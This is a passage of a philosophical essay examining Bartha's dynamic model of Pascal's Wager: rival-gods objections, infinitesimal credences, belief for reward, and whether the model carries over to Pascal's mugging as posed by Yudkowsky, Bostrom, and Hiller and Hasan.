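Bartha's rule does apply to this god, who counts as perverse, but the result is surprising. With the same credences, and the skeptic-favouring god in place of the virtuous one, wagering for "no god" scores 0.05 and wagering for the jealous god scores 0.02. Wagering for the skeptic-favouring god scores 0, since believing in any god forfeits its reward, so one update reduces its credence to 0. The credences are then about 0.009 in the jealous god and 0.991 in no god. No remaining god rewards atheism, so the next update moves all the credence to the jealous god.

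So the model can be used to answer Duncan, because the skeptic-favouring god loses however probable it was at first. This is somewhat reasonable, since a person who becomes surer that no god exists should also become surer that no god will reward atheists. But a person who starts with better odds as an atheist and follows the rule ends up certain of the jealous god, and some will take this as evidence against the rule.

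### Which gods count, and how little

Bartha's theory allows only real-valued credences. Oppy objects that anyone who accepts infinite utilities has no good reason to reject infinitesimal credences, which are greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. In the arithmetic Oppy proposes, halving an infinitesimal makes no difference. If a person's credence in God is infinitesimal, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager then scores the same as wagering, and the problem of mixed strategies returns.

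This result depends on his arithmetic. In other systems with infinitesimals, such as the surreal numbers, half an infinitesimal is smaller than the whole, so the outright wager still wins. But infinitesimals cause Bartha a second problem in any system. He gives earthly outcomes a value of 0 relative to salvation because the person prefers every *real* positive chance of salvation to them. The same person might still prefer an ordinary pleasant life to an infinitesimal chance of heaven, and a table of ones and zeros can't represent that preference.

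Pascal considered a game with one winning chance out of an infinity of chances. Hájek and Jackson say this may be the first reference to infinitesimal probability. They also report Sylvia Wenmackers's observation that Pascal excluded infinitesimal probability from the Wager itself. Wenmackers asks, too, whether people can have infinitesimal credences.

Oppy thinks we may need infinitesimal credences because of the number of possible gods. Gale's sidewalk-crack gods do not require them, because a person can give the first a credence of ½, the second ¼, the third ⅛ and so on. Cargile, however, has one god for each real number. At most ten of these gods can have a credence of 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have a positive credence that is not infinitesimal. Since there are uncountably many real numbers, nearly all of Cargile's gods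 must have a credence that is either 0 or infinitesimal. If strong stability has to take all of them into account, Oppy argues, some of the expected utilities will be undefined.

Bartha's restriction to gods "in the neighbourhood" is meant to exclude such large groups of gods. Oppy replies that it would be odd to admit the very perverse god, whose behaviour is hard to explain, but exclude the virtuous god, who might simply respect rationality and integrity. Oppy is right about the virtuous god and the cartels. The restriction is more convincing against Cargile's gods, whom nobody worships or fears.

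In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, Jackson and Rogers defend leaving gods out on more general grounds. They argue that any decision involves infinitely many ways the world could be, so we could never use decision theory if we had to list them all. This is a fair point, but in most decisions the possibilities we leave out would hardly affect the answer, whereas adding a single god to the Wager can reverse it.

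*Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* defends a much narrower limit on which religions a person must consider, arguing that some people are blameless or even praiseworthy for ignoring all but one. There would then be a Jewish version of the wager, a Christian one, a Muslim one and others. If this is right, those people don't need Bartha's model, because their decision tables contain only one god.

### Believing for the reward

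The oldest objection is that a reward is no reason to think anything more likely. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Clifford held that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. The updating rule seems to break this principle at every step, because it changes credences without new evidence.

In The Philosophers' Magazine, Bartha replies that recent work on pragmatic encroachment undermines the idea that any belief is completely independent of practical considerations. Pragmatic encroachment is the view that what is at stake can affect whether a belief is justified. For example, someone might reasonably believe that a cake contains no nuts until a guest with a severe allergy asks for a slice.

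This reply may be enough against Clifford, but it doesn't support the updating rule. Because the guest is allergic, the host needs *more* evidence before believing, but the allergy doesn't change how likely it is that there are nuts. Bartha needs the attraction of a reward to raise a credence without any change in the evidence. He can't reply that the rule only describes what wagering does to people, because he also uses it to decide which credences are acceptable.

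Bartha's other reply draws on Sober (2018), in *The Arbitrary Prudentialism of Pascal's Wager and How to Overcome It*. Sober objects that Pascal doesn't take practical reasoning far enough, because he lets it change a person's belief in God but not their "theology", the assumptions about whom God would reward. In 1994 Mougin and Sober had pointed out that a person could instead keep their view about God's existence and revise their theology. Sober's own model, which also borrows from Skyrms, lets both change together, so it can end in stable atheism as well as stable belief.

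Atheism can also win under Bartha's own rule if the reward for atheists doesn't come from a god. Jackson and Rogers call a godless version of Mougin and Sober's X-theology "Atheism+". In this version, undiscovered laws of nature send atheists to heaven. In an example where the jealous god has a credence of 0.02, Atheism+ 0.05 and ordinary atheism 0.93, both atheist wagers score 0.05, because an atheist of either kind gets the reward if Atheism+ is true. The wager on the jealous god scores 0.02. The credence in the jealous god falls to about 0.008 after one update and about 0.001 after two.

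The jealous god won against the skeptic-favouring god with these same numbers. The difference is that someone who becomes an atheist gives up belief in the skeptic-favouring god but not in Atheism+. This doesn't refute Bartha, because he had already accepted in 2007 that the Wager would lead some people to atheism. But it means that, in his model, people may not all come to believe in a god even if they all follow the rule.

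### Many gods without dynamics

Later writers have mostly gone back to comparing wagers with fixed credences. Jackson and Rogers assume that nobody can enjoy infinite happiness at any moment, so an infinite reward is a finite amount of happiness each day, forever. They multiply each day's happiness or suffering by the credence in the worldview in which it would occur, add up the results over longer and longer periods, and find the ratio the totals approach.

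Jackson and Rogers imagine Peter, who is choosing among eight worldviews. His credence is 0.5 in atheism, 0.2 in universalism, 0.03 each in Islam, Hinduism and Mormonism, and 0.01 in Christianity, with the remaining 0.2 split between two worldviews whose afterlives are long but finite. Atheism is ahead for the first hundred years. In the long run Islam scores 5, Hinduism and Mormonism 4, Christianity 3 and everything else 2. Islam comes first because its hell, in their simplified version, is twice as bad as the Hindu or Mormon one, so avoiding it is worth more. Universalism ties for last even though Peter thinks it far more likely than Islam, because he goes to its heaven whatever he chooses. Jackson and Rogers thus reach Bartha's result that nice gods finish last, but without changing any credences.

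Eddy Chen and Daniel Rubio use surreal numbers for the utilities. Hájek and Jackson report that in this theory wagering outright is better than any mixed strategy, as it should be, but that the Wager no longer works for every positive credence. If heaven is worth ω and a person's credence in God is 1/ω, the chance of heaven has an expected value of 1, and an ordinary good life could easily be worth more.

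None of these writers answers the 2012 model, and few philosophers seem to have responded to it since 2018. Jackson and Rogers list Bartha's chapter among defences of the Wager but discuss only his 2007 paper, and the survey by Hájek and Jackson also covers the 2007 theory without the dynamics. A theory with fixed credences doesn't have to defend the updating rule or consider whether belief in a perverse cartel would be stable, but it still has to deal with jealous cartels. If a lone jealous god has a credence of 0.4 and two cartel gods have 0.3 each, wagering for either cartel god has a 0.6 chance of winning before any updating.

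## Pascal's mugging: what carries over and what does not

Pascal's mugging is a puzzle about expected utility that resembles the Wager but has finite stakes. A stranger asks for a small sum and promises an enormous reward or threatens an enormous punishment. The story is almost certainly false, but if the stakes are large enough, paying has a higher expected utility than refusing. Bartha designed his theory for infinite rewards, so the mugging tests how much of it depends on them.

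### The stranger's offer

The puzzle comes from a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The number 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes that many levels high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

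Yudkowsky argues that the credence does not shrink as fast as the number grows, at least for someone who follows Solomonoff induction, a standard formal version of Occam's razor. Solomonoff induction halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. A very short program can describe 3↑↑↑↑3, so putting that number in the threat lowers the threat's probability only a little while raising the stakes enormously.

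Yudkowsky would not pay the mugger, but he couldn't say what was wrong with the argument. He considered lowering the probability of any hypothesis that needs a vast amount of computation. But the same penalty might oblige us to think that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop needs less computation.

Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) rewrites the puzzle as a dialogue with Pascal as the victim. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to come back the next day with more money than Pascal's wallet holds if Pascal hands it over. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents, and Pascal replies that such a large repayment is much less likely. This is a good answer as long as his credence falls faster than the promised sum rises.

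The mugger gets round it by asking Pascal, before naming a figure, how likely it is that he has magic powers and will use them to keep *any* promise he makes. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸). The expected value of accepting is now 100 happy days, compared with the one day the money is worth, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

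Bostrom's Pascal accepts that the value of happy days adds up without limit, and he neither dislikes risk nor cares less about later days. He has doubts about infinite values, but the mugger says his own powers are "strictly finite". Objections to the Wager's use of infinite value therefore don't help Pascal here.

### Whether rival rewards cancel

Yudkowsky thought the many-gods objection easily defeated the original Wager, because one can argue that infinite expected utilities cancel out. But finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. He gave the example of an AI that calculated all these probabilities and would then choose based on any tiny differences between them.

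Bartha would reject the first half of this contrast. In his theory the infinite rewards of rival gods don't cancel, because each wager's score depends on the credences. Small differences in credence therefore decide the Wager too. His updating rule then enlarges these differences, turning odds of 1.001 to 1 between two jealous gods into about 60 to 1 after twelve updates and about 3,600 to 1 after thirteen.

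Bartha's Wager is even more sensitive to small differences in credence than the mugging is. Earthly losses count for nothing relative to salvation, so the slightest lead in credence settles the choice between two jealous gods who offer equal rewards. In Bostrom's case, paying has to raise the chance of the reward by more than 10⁻¹⁸ to be worth handing over the wallet, but the mugger can always lower this threshold by promising a larger reward.

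### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan's *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (online 2023, print 2025) continues Bostrom's dialogue and uses a version of the many-gods objection against the mugger.

Their Pascal first tries to protect himself by choosing his credences carefully. He sets the chance that a promise of x happy days comes true at 1 in 10⁶(x + 1,000), which keeps the expected value of any single promise below a millionth of a day. He also guesses that the chance of the mugger promising x days is 1 in 2ˣ. The mugger then brings in a Boss, who claims that 2ˣ colleagues are silently making the same promise. Their number offsets the 1 in 2ˣ chance, so Pascal must add infinitely many terms that approach a millionth of a day, and the total is unlimited. Giving the Boss's story a credence of one in 1,000 quadrillion doesn't help, because a fraction of an unlimited total is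 still unlimited.

Pascal can make the total small again with credences that fall exponentially. But he would be choosing them only to keep his wallet, and the Boss could always claim greater powers.

A passing stranger then points out that Pascal has considered only what might happen if he pays. Someone else in the alley might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days *because* he refused. The mugger calls this outlandish, but his own story is no less outlandish. If Pascal gives both stories a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, paying is worth 100 happy days and refusing is worth 100 happy days plus the wallet, so he should refuse.

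Hiller and Hasan explain the mugger's trick in terms of salience, where a possibility is salient once a person has included it in the calculation. The mugger gets Pascal to include the remote rewards for paying but not the equally remote rewards for refusing. Once Pascal sees that each reward on one side is matched by one of the same size and probability on the other, he can ignore both sets.

This reasoning does not justify ignoring all small probabilities. A single car journey has only a slight chance of making the climate worse, but it is more likely to do harm than good, so the risk counts. The mugger objects that we can divide any large risk into tiny ones. For example, the chance that he will knock Pascal out during any particular quadrillionth of a second is negligible. The stranger answers that stepping back lowers every one of those chances and no opposing chances offset them, so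 Pascal steps back.

The symmetry might fail because the mugger has given his word. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post argues that people keep their word more often than would happen by chance. If this applies even slightly to muggers with magic powers, the reward is more likely if Pascal pays than if he refuses.

Hiller and Hasan reply with Bayes's theorem. Someone who could grant quadrillions of happy days would have little need for Pascal's wallet, so the mugger's request for it is evidence against his having that power. If such a being is a thousand times less likely than an ordinary swindler to make this request, Pascal should cut his credence that the mugger has the power to about a thousandth of what it was.

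This seems right about the powers, but it doesn't restore the symmetry. Pascal can doubt the powers more than before and still think that the mugger, if he has them, will use them for people who pay. The unmentioned rewards for refusing would have to make up the difference to within about 10⁻¹⁸ in Bostrom's case and far more closely in Yudkowsky's.

Giving every story that breaks the laws of nature the same minimum probability would produce an exact match. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal suggests this, but the stranger rejects it because some of these stories combine several others and should be less likely than their parts. The stranger instead claims that Pascal has no reason to value one set of remote outcomes above the other, and admits that if he had one, perhaps he should pay. But lacking a reason to think that one total is larger doesn't give Pascal a reason to think that they are equal.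 The many-muggers reply makes it much less obvious that Pascal should pay, but doesn't quite show that he shouldn't.

### Bartha's model with finite stakes

Nobody seems to have applied Bartha's 2012 model to the mugging. Hiller and Hasan don't cite him, and the index of the 2018 book *Pascal's Wager* has no entry for the mugging, Bostrom or Yudkowsky. None of these authors proposed the test that follows, although it uses only Bartha's definitions and updating rule.

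In 2007 Bartha pointed out that relative utility adds nothing when a person's preferences obey Continuity. The relative utilities are then ordinary utilities, rescaled so that the base-point is 0 and the best outcome is 1. Bostrom's Pascal has preferences of this kind. If the base-point is losing the wallet and getting nothing for it, his table looks like this:

| | The mugger will deliver (10⁻¹⁶) | The mugger won't deliver |
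|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1 | 0 |
| Keep the wallet | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ |

Relative utilities give Pascal no new reason to refuse the mugger. Paying scores 10⁻¹⁶ and keeping the wallet scores 10⁻¹⁸, so paying is 100 times better, as Bostrom's mugger calculated.

The size of the promise also matters again. Under the Parallax Postulate, a god can't attract followers by improving on a heaven that is already infinitely good, but the mugger can improve a finite offer just by adding days. Hájek similarly worried that if heaven had a finite value, rival sects could start a bidding war. Duncan replies that the finite number only represents how far salvation surpasses earthly goods, so no sect gains by raising it. Pascal can't use this reply, because the mugger's number is the number of days he actually promises.

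The effect on the updating rule is easiest to see with two rival muggers. Suppose Pascal has only one wallet and is sure that exactly one of them is honest. The score for paying mugger i is pᵢ × uᵢ, where pᵢ is Pascal's credence that this mugger is the honest one and uᵢ is the utility of what he promises. The updating rule multiplies this score by pᵢ again, so the new credence is proportional to pᵢ² × uᵢ.

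If the promises are equal, the odds square, as they do for two jealous gods. If they are unequal, a large enough promise beats any prior odds. Let A have a credence of 0.9 and B only 0.1, but let B promise ten times as many days:

| Updates | Credence in A | Credence in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.868 | 0.132 |
| 4 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| 5 | 0.256 | 0.744 |
| 6 | 0.012 | 0.988 |

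If B had promised only eight times as many days, A would have won. The mugger whose promise had the higher expected utility at the start always wins, because the ratio between the two expected utilities squares at each update. An ordinary expected-utility calculation would have given the same result straight away, so the rule adds only near-certainty that the winning mugger is honest.

Applied to Bostrom's single mugger, the rule raises Pascal's credence from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹⁴, then to 10⁻¹⁰, then to about 0.01, and to almost 1 on the fourth update. If the mugger had promised only the 10 quadrillion days that made the deal fair, Pascal's credence would have stayed at 10⁻¹⁶. So under this rule, a bigger promise makes the mugger's story more credible. Pascal reasons better earlier in the dialogue, where he trusts the mugger less when the sum is bigger.

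### Paying without believing

But Pascal has no reason to use the rule in the mugging. Bartha lets credences change because wagering for a god tends to produce belief in it. The mugger wants only the wallet, and Pascal can hand it over while still thinking the chance of a reward is one in 10 quadrillion.

The same difference means that Bartha's answer to perverse gods does not work against Hiller and Hasan's reply. Unlike followers of a perverse god, Pascal can believe in someone who rewards him for keeping his wallet and still get the reward by refusing to pay.

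Bartha's stability test upsets an even split between two jealous gods, but it also cannot upset the balance between the two sets of remote rewards, because nothing in the mugging drives the updates. A small difference in probability therefore stays small. It can still decide the choice if the mugger multiplies it by a large enough number, which was Yudkowsky's original point.

A mugger who asked for belief would be a harder case for Bartha. Suppose he promised 10¹⁸ happy days to anyone who sincerely came to believe in his powers, and acquiring the belief meant giving up one happy day. Bartha's reason for revising credences would then apply, and four updates would raise Pascal's credence from one in 10 quadrillion to near-certainty. Bartha could avoid this by restricting the rule to infinite rewards. But the steps that produce belief work the same way whatever the size of the reward, so he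 would need another reason for the restriction.
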